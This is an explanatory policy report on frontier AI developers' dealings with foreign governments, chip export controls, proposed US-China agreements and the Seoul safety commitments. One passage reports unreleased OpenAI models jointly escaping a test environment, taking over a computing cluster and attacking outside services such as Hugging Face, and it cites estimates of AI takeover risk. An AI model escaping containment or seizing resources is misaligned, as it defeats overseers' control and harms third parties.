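# How AI developers deal with foreign governments and international safety processes

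## Why AI developers deal with foreign governments

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and almost all of them are headquartered in the United States or China. Governments elsewhere still have a stake in what these companies build, because their citizens and ministries use the models, a misbehaving model may damage their networks, and their security depends partly on which country has the strongest systems. The companies have therefore ended up with something like a foreign policy. They brief some governments before others, lobby for or against limits on trade with China, and take positions on whether rival countries should agree to slow AI development.

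These decisions matter more as AI approaches what writers in the field call transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and the balance of power between states on the scale of an industrial revolution. Several authors have published playbooks, which are plans or checklists of what developers or governments should do in the period just before it.

### The parties

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a rough indication of which companies belong to this group, using ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, four US companies ranked highest: Anthropic (1,503 points), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Two Chinese companies followed, Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek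 (1,424). The points work like chess ratings, and under the standard formula the 79-point gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61 times in 100.

That gap is narrow, but votes on chat answers are weak evidence about the abilities that worry governments most, such as finding flaws in software. A gap in ratings also does not convert directly into a capability lead, which is the time a rival would need to match a developer's or country's current best model.

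A developer's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for the US companies is the US government. Allied states are countries with security ties to that government, such as the United Kingdom or Japan. The third group is every other state where people use the models or where the models may do harm. Such a state may have no frontier developer of its own, no security treaty with the United States and no access to a model before its public release.

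### Three choices

A developer that has trained a new model, or has discovered that one of its systems caused an incident, must decide whether to tell only its home government, brief allied governments too, or let everyone wait for the public announcement. Such briefings usually go to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An institute that tests a model itself does not have to take the company's word for what the model can do. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of US policy towards China, credits the British-led summit process that began in 2023 with linking the institutes to the leading companies. The essay also predicts that US allies will be increasingly shut out as the most advanced work becomes secret.

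The second decision is whether to support export controls on chips. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to certain countries or foreign nationals. Chip controls are meant to limit access to compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The reasoning is that software and ideas spread easily, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that few firms can make, so a government that restricts their sale can restrict which models a rival can train. The United States began imposing sweeping chip controls on China in October 2022. These controls apply beyond US territory and, as The Cairo Review recounts, drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes. A developer can lobby for tighter or looser controls, or take no position.

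A developer must also decide whether to seek coordination that includes China. The case for doing so starts from competition. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter, whose text Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published the month before, argues more exactly that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to confirm that the others had stopped.

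A pause in AI development would require verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. Arms control treaties have relied on inspectors and satellites to count missiles. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Verification technology is immature, so the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed in August 2026 that CAISI and industry form a consortium to prototype it and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

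Chip controls affect the prospects for coordination. IFP recommends closing gaps in the controls because it believes a longer US lead would buy time to manage the risks. The same report also recommends using the existing US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. The Cairo Review's essayist thinks the controls and coordination are incompatible, because no global safety regime can work without China and the controls drive China away. Much of the disagreement is about how Beijing will respond to pressure, which neither text settles.

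### Why the choices fall to companies

AI companies take part in diplomacy, ordinarily the business of states, partly because a developer knows its models before any state does. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that companies often use new models internally to advance their own research before releasing them. The delay before release can be long. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR's findings, published on 5 November 2026, listed three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. A foreign government that followed only public releases could not have examined any of them. Anthropic has argued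 that the industry should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reported in September.

Some of this knowledge becomes public through safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024 made such policies an international expectation. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its model GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating and explained that it means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown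 security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

However, a company's own reading of its tests can be wrong or poorly argued. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey on model use cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. If an allied government receives only the developer's summary, its view of the risk will have the same kinds of weaknesses.

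AI products and accidents also cross borders. IFP reports that in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and UK AISI have since reported similar but less complex incidents. Nothing in the method limited such an attack to targets in the developer's own country, and no outside government could have studied the models beforehand because they were unreleased. The technology's benefits cross borders too. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the bottleneck is now repairing flaws rather than finding them. Other countries run much of the same software, so if their governments learn about the flaws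 late, repairs there will be delayed.

Finally, a developer can lobby on foreign policy but remains subject to one government's law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export control powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.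 It complied, and switched the models off for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June after a review.

Anthropic had for years urged the US government to keep strict export controls on chips. In June the government used related powers on Anthropic's own product, and customers in every country lost access. Foreign governments had no formal part in the decision. A US developer can therefore keep a promise to give an allied state early or continued access to a model only if the US government allows it.

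Lobbying may also fail. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for regulation and a broader slowdown of AI development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

### How close developers say they are to automating AI research

The urgency of these dealings comes largely from the prospect of automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If this greatly speeds up progress, governments will have less time to react to each new model, and a small lead could grow quickly.

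On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher. On 18 November OpenAI reported that its agents had succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. It cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

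Anthropic reported on 17 September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leads" is the level just below full autonomy on a scale that starts at no AI involvement. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

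Both companies evaluated themselves. METR's November study of Anthropic is better evidence because METR is an outsider, although it relied on access that Anthropic granted and on Anthropic's version of a public capability index. METR estimated that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. At that rate, a six-month lead equals nearly a year of progress at the earlier rate.

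IFP, however, observed in August that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities generally. This may be compatible with METR's finding, since METR looked at one company and drew on models that the public had not seen. IFP also acknowledges that, if other bottlenecks start to limit progress, even full automation might only maintain the present trend.

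### The developer's conflict of interest

A developer may gain commercially from the policy it recommends on safety grounds. Chip controls are the clearest example. Anthropic supports them for national security reasons, but they also deny compute to companies that compete with it. In May 2025 Clark told an audience of investors and officials that if DeepSeek had access to arbitrarily large amounts of compute, "they might become a closer competitor". The Cairo Review pointedly quotes this remark. It could refer to a danger to the United States or to Anthropic's market position, and listeners cannot tell which matters more to Clark.

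A chipmaker that opposes controls also has a commercial interest, because it wants to sell chips. A leading company may favor an agreement that keeps companies in their current order, while one that is behind may favor a pause that binds only the leader. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who is in front. This is probably correct, but it also excuses Anthropic from pausing alone. Briefing a foreign government can both serve the public and help a company win a customer.

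The conflict is harder to manage because AI developers control most of the evidence. Way Into AI's newsletter *What mattered · week 47* (2026) noted in November that most of the evidence on self-improving AI still came from the companies themselves. Its list for that week included a slide from Anthropic's stock-market flotation, where figures that alarm a foreign ministry can please investors.

A policy can be right even if the company proposing it stands to gain, so a reader has to look for other signs. One is whether the company gives up something significant when it follows its own advice, though this takes care to judge. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, computing power for that class of model fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads the company analysed. According to OpenAI, other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so total use hardly changed.

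IFP also supports tighter chip controls and does not train frontier models, so the case for controls does not depend on developers' word alone. But groups in this field vary in how independent they are of developers. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic's early funders included Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is also a major donor to CSET, which was an early source of the idea that controls on key technologies could slow China's AI development. Former CSET staff went on to drive the Biden administration's export controls from inside the White House and the Commerce Department.

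## What published plans advise on allies, chips and China

Most published plans for the period leading up to transformative AI address governments and leave companies to work out their own part. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) is an exception. Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it for Anthropic or a developer in a similar position. Anthropic allowed him to share it but did not commit to following it, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

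Bowman's top priority for a developer in the early period is to stay close to the frontier while keeping within demanding safety limits, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute to safety. He also wants the company to protect its research secrets, prepare for a possible pause and help governments strengthen society's defences. He expected the weights of transformative models, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy the models, to become one of the most sought-after geopolitical resources in history, but his list contains no advice on briefing allied states, chip controls or talks with China. He assumed that governments would be making most of the major decisions by the time models were broadly superhuman. He thought a developer still making such decisions then should help pass them to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

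Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in a reply to Bowman's text that this was not a clear enough exit plan. He wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between the first transformative systems and wildly superhuman ones. Developers could use their own AI systems to help secure that delay, for instance by improving satellite tracking of data centres so that states could check an agreement. Later plans differ mostly over who should provide the delay and what they should give up for it.

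### Sorting plans by time and political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ordered five scenarios by political will and estimated how much time each would leave for safety work. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute, and in Plan E almost nobody tries. Greenblatt put the risk of AI systems taking control from humans at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, though these figures are his own judgement and there are no past cases to check them against. Despite the lower risk under Plan A, he advised people to concentrate on Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most.

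Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, applies the same letters to relations between states. His essay is a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and most of the group's employees tentatively agreed with it. In his version of Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and then "burns" it, meaning it stops racing ahead and uses the time for automated AI safety research. It cooperates with willing AI projects and sabotages unwilling ones, such as Chinese projects. Marsh thinks an agreement with China is better and more achievable than Plan B, though he considers Plans C and D the most likely outcomes and Plan A the least likely.

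Marsh wants the US government to start with a narrow agreement with China, in which the two countries tell each other about their AI progress and let each other verify activity in their large data centres. Neither would have to slow down yet. He wants this early because verification will get harder as China learns to make more of its own chips and the world's stock of chips grows. It would help to have a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are, and equipment that restricts a data centre to inference (running finished models for users) so that nobody can train new models there. Marsh expects companies to fight any agreement that unplugs their chips, because they would lose most of their revenue. Inference-only equipment would let them keep serving customers.

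He does not take a side on export controls, and opinion on them within AI Futures varies. His uncertainty comes from bargaining theory, in which a country accepts an agreement only if it expects to do better with it than without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement creates 100 points of benefit for the two countries to divide, and that in a race the United States expects 45 points and China 25. Both would accept an equal split. If tighter controls shift ten points from China to the United States, the United States expects 55 from a race and China 15. China would then accept worse terms, but the United States would refuse an equal split. A longer US lead therefore makes an agreement easier to reach if China is the reluctant party, but it can prevent an even-handed one if the United States is.

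### The agreement in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the group's recommended plan as a year-by-year story. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group does not predict that this will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release on 9 July.

*AI 2040* uses different letters for the plans than the earlier scheme. Marsh's "burn the lead", formerly Plan B, is now Plan C, in which the US government adds modest safeguards that cause no more than a few months' delay. Plan B now means fighting China, possibly by sabotage. SmarterX, an AI research and education company, describes it in a summary as the work of a US-led coalition. Plan D is still the unrestrained race, and a new Plan S shuts down AI development.

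In Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then locate existing chips, using sales records and the fact that large data centres are hard to hide, and move them to sites that each country's auditors can inspect. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the plan, says the group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a hidden project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one to two years to prepare.

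Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave more detail in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July. Companies would publish how they train models and what happens in their research data centres, but keep conversations with customers private. Other companies and countries could then catch up. If the agreement collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing capacity built since it began, so that a renewed race would not be much faster than the old one. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that they could be destroyed without attacking either homeland.

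That last idea would require a large concession from a US ally. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason was that the sites would be easy to destroy. Mowshowitz thinks the hosts would agree if the economics were favourable. The plan's supporters also differ on how much influence other countries would have. Alexander calls them observers without a real vote, who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, and he regards their inclusion as a nice gesture. Kokotajlo says the two powers would consult other countries from the start and bring most major ones into a consortium within a year or two, partly because those countries hold much of the chip supply chain. His version is more realistic, because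 joint control of the chip supply would be hard to establish if the Netherlands, Japan or Taiwan refused to cooperate.

Kokotajlo thinks US chip controls have probably made cooperation with China less likely, and the reason he stresses most is smuggling. If China's government does not know where smuggled chips have gone, it cannot prove to the United States that no secret project is using them, even if it wants an agreement. He tentatively favors either enforcing the controls or repealing them. On this reasoning, a developer that lobbies for tighter controls should also lobby for the staff and tracking needed to enforce them.

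Plan A depends on companies, although it gives them less to do than governments. In the group's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify US compliance. US companies own many of the data centres that Chinese inspectors would have to see, so a developer's refusal to open its sites could block an agreement. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview also urges companies to set up divisions to develop verification devices, inference-only equipment and auditing tools that protect privacy.

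### Preparing for an agreement while extending the lead

IFP also addresses the US government, but its 23 recommendations do not depend on the president having already decided to slow AI down. It chose measures that should be worth having even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than feared. Under its version of pacing, the government would identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute towards safety research or towards making existing AI more widely useful.

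Seven of IFP's recommendations aim to extend the US lead, six to develop technology for verifying an agreement and two to prepare for international cooperation. IFP does not say how long a lead it wants. To extend the lead, Congress and the Commerce Department would strengthen controls on chipmaking equipment from the United States and its allies, close gaps in the chip controls and track where US chips are sold. The government would also help companies resist hostile distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs.

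Under IFP's plan, allied states that make chipmaking equipment would face tighter limits on selling it, and those with national AI institutes would collaborate on guidelines for managing automated AI research and on the technical capacity for verification. IFP wants the US-China dialogue to address similar topics, with joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and preparations for verification. It also asks US intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute independently, which would give the United States some protection if China refused inspections.

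IFP addresses one recommendation directly to frontier companies, asking them and industry bodies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research. Foreign governments would benefit without negotiating for access. A company could also join the proposed verification consortium. IFP does not tell companies how to lobby on chips, so a developer that cites the report in support of controls is drawing its own conclusion.

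### Stopping, and threatening to stop others

The most demanding plan comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. Verification is central to the design, and the plan requires strong support from both governments. No one would have a lead to use, because dangerous development would stop everywhere until it could proceed safely.

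In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, MIRI's Nate Soares argues for going further than *AI 2040* because he expects people who use AI systems to solve the safety problem to converge on wrong answers and then press ahead. AI Futures prefers continued but slower progress because it doubts that a full halt would last. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points to the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which by his reckoning barely lasted two years. Better chips and methods would also make secret training easier over time. Alexander accepts that both points also apply to Plan A, and concludes that the parties must get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

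Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took a very different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which relies on deterrence. If one state appears about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage should make each state hesitate to seek such an advantage. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want governments to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, and want the United States to make more chips at home.

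*Superintelligence Strategy* is written for states, so its consequences for developers have to be inferred. A long lead would make a company's data centres a target, and the company would need security strong enough to slow an attack by a major power. Mowshowitz sees the destruction of new compute in *AI 2040* as a version of the same idea.

### The advice side by side

The table compares the six plans on the three choices. Where the advice is for governments, a developer has to infer its own role.

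| Plan and audience | Lead and political support assumed | Briefing and working with allied states | Chip controls | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, *The Checklist*: a frontier developer | Company at or near the frontier; ordinary politics | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Marsh, Plans A to D: US government | From an agreement (A) or a lead of a year or more (B) to company races (C, D) | In Plan B, cooperate with willing AI projects | Undecided; build a chip registry | Prefer an agreement; begin with mutual transparency |
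| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*, Plan A: US government | US ahead; both governments committed | Bring into the agreement, with disputed influence | Kokotajlo would enforce or repeal them | Verified slowdown for about a decade |
| IFP: mainly US government | US lead of unstated length; some government support | Joint work by national institutes; tighter limits on allied chipmaking equipment | Tighten | Use the existing dialogue to prepare guidelines and verification |
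| Scher and colleagues: governments | No lead used; very strong support in both countries | A coalition led by the US and China | Limits on the scale of training, with verification | Halt dangerous development together |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*: governments | A large lead invites sabotage; states able to deter each other | Shared interest in keeping chips from rogue actors | Track chips and stop smuggling | Mutual deterrence |

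Much of the disagreement between the plans comes from their assumptions, which are listed in the second column. Bowman assumes ordinary politics, so he advises on what a company can do by itself. Scher and colleagues assume that two governments are ready to restrict their own industries, and a company can't carry out their plan without such governments. A developer should therefore work out which assumptions match its situation before it borrows a plan's advice. How far ahead it is and the attitude of its home government affect each of the three choices.

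### One developer in two situations

None of the plans deals specifically with a US developer whose best model is three months ahead of its nearest rival's and whose government takes little interest in AI risk, so the conclusions here are inferences. In Greenblatt's scheme, this developer is in Plan C if its leaders want to use their lead for safety, and in Plan D if only a few employees do.

A developer with a three-month lead gains little time by slowing down alone. Kokotajlo estimates that frontier companies use perhaps half of their compute for research and training, and that reducing this to 20% would slow progress by 25% to 50%. If only the leader did this, a rival moving at full speed would catch up in 12 months at the smaller slowdown (3 ÷ 0.25) and in 6 months at the larger (3 ÷ 0.5). In both cases the leader would have delayed its own progress by three months in total before losing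 first place. A gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period. The calculation is too pessimistic if the rival copies the leader, as Kokotajlo believes Chinese companies often do, because the rival then slows as well. He still considers three months nowhere near enough to make superintelligence safe.

When there is no interested government to pass on warnings, allied states depend more on what the developer tells them. If the developer publishes information about its automated research, as IFP recommends, all of them can read it without any diplomatic arrangement. Some findings will be too sensitive to publish, and Bowman's list doesn't cover how to decide which governments should receive them.

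Chip controls on China will not protect the developer's three-month lead if its nearest rival is another US company. They may still widen the national lead, but that is a separate benefit, and the developer should not present one as the other. An indifferent government is also likely to enforce controls poorly, which is the situation Kokotajlo most wants to avoid. The developer would therefore do better to press for enforcement and a chip registry than for new restrictions.

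The developer cannot commit the United States to an agreement with China, but it can make one easier to reach later. It could test inference-only equipment in one of its own data centres, or help build devices that let an inspector confirm what chips are doing without seeing customers' data. Neither step would reduce its lead much.

If the same developer had a supportive government and a one-year lead over all its rivals, the same arithmetic would give it 48 months before a rival caught up at the smaller slowdown and 24 at the larger. The total delay would be one year in both cases. One year is at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan B, and it may not be enough, because Kokotajlo thinks the safety work will probably take longer.

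Government support changes the situation at least as much as the extra nine months do. The government can limit research compute at every US company at once, so the leader can slow down without losing its place to a domestic competitor. After criticism from the researcher Richard Ngo, Kokotajlo now thinks that *AI 2040* should have begun with US regulation, followed by an agreement if China raced ahead. The developer could contribute most by supporting a limit that applies to itself, including while it is ahead.

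The developer's dealings with foreign governments would also go through official channels. It could brief allied institutes with its government's approval and supply models or staff for the joint verification work that IFP proposes. IFP would use the government's support to tighten chip controls. Marsh would first ask whether a longer lead would make the US government less willing to negotiate. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is more likely than China to refuse an agreement, because being ahead makes the situation look acceptable. The developer may therefore have the most influence when its government is least open to arguments for an agreement.

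If the government did choose Plan A, the developer would give up a lot. It would have to publish its training methods and accept foreign inspectors, and its competitors would catch up. A developer that says it favours an agreement with China could show it is sincere by stating in advance which of these terms it would accept.

### Spending the lead or trading it for an agreement

The two main camps both assume that superintelligence may be only a few years away, a premise many people reject. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds *AI 2040* so implausible that he struggles to know where to begin. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. IFP's recommendations depend less on the premise, because IFP chose them to be useful whether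 or not it is true.

People who would use a lead in AI to do safety work doubt that China will accept a verifiable agreement in time. Their plan depends on the leader stopping the race when it is time to do that work, and on automated research producing reliable safety methods in the months available. Some also think that a strong lead improves the prospects for talks. Anthropic argues that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if democracies lead.

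Marsh's best objection is that a race has no good ending for the country winning it. The United States could use its advantage to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it does not fully trust. China might foresee either outcome and escalate, possibly to war. The two could also reach an agreement later, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production. This objection is serious for a government that could have negotiated earlier, but weaker against a company in Plan C, which has no power to negotiate and has to do something with the months it has.

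People who would give up the US lead in return for an agreement with China assume that both countries could come to prefer a tie to a race. Kokotajlo concedes that China's leaders probably do not want an agreement today, because they expect their position to improve with time. He thinks they could change their minds if they feared losing control of AI or realised they would not catch up. The agreement would also have to last long enough for the safety work to be done, and inspectors would have to be able to detect cheating.

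The best objection to this side applies even if the inspections work perfectly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it details how governments would see each other's compute but gives no procedure for making decisions. The two countries would have to decide repeatedly when AI systems were safe enough to become more capable. Kokotajlo thinks that if they disagreed after several years, a renewed race could involve ten or even a hundred times as much compute. His remedy, destroying the new data centres, is another decision that one side might refuse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the plan oversimplifies American politics by having a US president rapidly compel companies to cooperate and bind the country for a decade.

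The *AI 2040* team gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. A developer therefore needs a plan for the much more likely case in which no agreement is reached, and the best option the team offers for that case is using the developer's lead for safety work. Meanwhile, the developer should avoid actions that would make an agreement harder to reach, such as keeping chips in undeclared locations, opposing any inspection of its data centres, or lobbying for chip controls that nobody will enforce.

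## What the Seoul commitments require and whether companies have kept them

Companies made the Seoul commitments publicly and in their own names, so these carry more weight than a playbook, which a developer is free to ignore. The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, and twenty companies from six countries have signed. The commitments are voluntary and deal mainly with severe risks from frontier models.

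### The eight commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text of the commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework should show how the company effectively manages the risks of its frontier models, is accountable for doing so, and is appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

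Five of the eight numbered paragraphs belong to the first outcome. Under paragraph I, the company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It should consider outside evaluations as well as its own. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them, and checks how close each model is to reaching them. Under paragraph III, the company describes its safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. Paragraph IV covers what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and paragraph V commits it to keep improving its ability to do all this.

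The second outcome has only paragraph VI, in which the company promises to follow the first five paragraphs and to assign people and resources to the work. The third outcome has two paragraphs, VII and VIII. Paragraph VII requires public transparency, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Paragraph VIII requires the company to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

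Paragraph IV contains the strictest promise. A company may keep developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government repeated those words in its press release.

However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own residual risk. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the thresholds had no precise, agreed definition. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter threshold would have broken its promise. The text also uses "as appropriate" four times, each time leaving the company some choice about when to test or whom to involve. Finally, a company may change its approach to meeting the three outcomes, as long as it publicly explains the change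 and its reasons.

### Which governments the text names

The text does not name any government that should receive information. It refers to "home governments", defined by where a company has its headquarters. Paragraph I lists them as possible evaluators, and paragraph II lists them as advisers on thresholds. Paragraph VII says companies should share detail that is too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Governments in general appear only in the third outcome and paragraph VIII, neither of which entitles a particular foreign government to anything.

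A company may still decide that an allied state is a trusted actor and share information with it, and under paragraph I a home government may approve a foreign institute as an evaluator. But a US developer that showed its sensitive test results to CAISI and no other government would be keeping its promise.

The UK is in this weak position even though it co-announced the commitments. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters there. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory is Google, whose home government is the US. South Korea, the other host, is the home government of Naver and Samsung but has no better claim than the UK to information from OpenAI or Anthropic.

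The definition works the same way for Chinese signatories. A US company and a Chinese company could both comply with paragraph VII while sharing their most sensitive findings only with their own governments, which are rivals. Paragraph II does ask companies to align their thresholds with international agreements that their home governments have joined, but that request adds little where no such agreement exists. A developer that wants to brief an allied government can cite the Seoul text as support, but the text does not require it to give the briefing.

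### Who signed and who published a framework

The first sixteen companies signed in May 2024. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China had also joined. The table sorts all twenty by home country and by status on METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025.

| Home country | Framework published | Partial document | No framework |
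|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | | | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | | | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |

Around the time of the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. NVIDIA, which had signed just before the deadline, published its framework soon after it, bringing the count to twelve in March (METR, 2025). By December METR no longer described xAI's framework as a draft. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

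*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish safety policies, including all three from China. That matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are counted among the eight. China's two top-ranked developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had made similar domestic commitments.

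The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The institute's earlier *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented, but METR's list supports the newer finding. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to the EU's AI Office. An unpublished framework would still not satisfy the Seoul text.

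A company can publish a framework and still not have kept all of its commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories shortly after the Paris summit and concluded that most had not fully kept theirs. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral, although Meta had published a framework and xAI had a draft.

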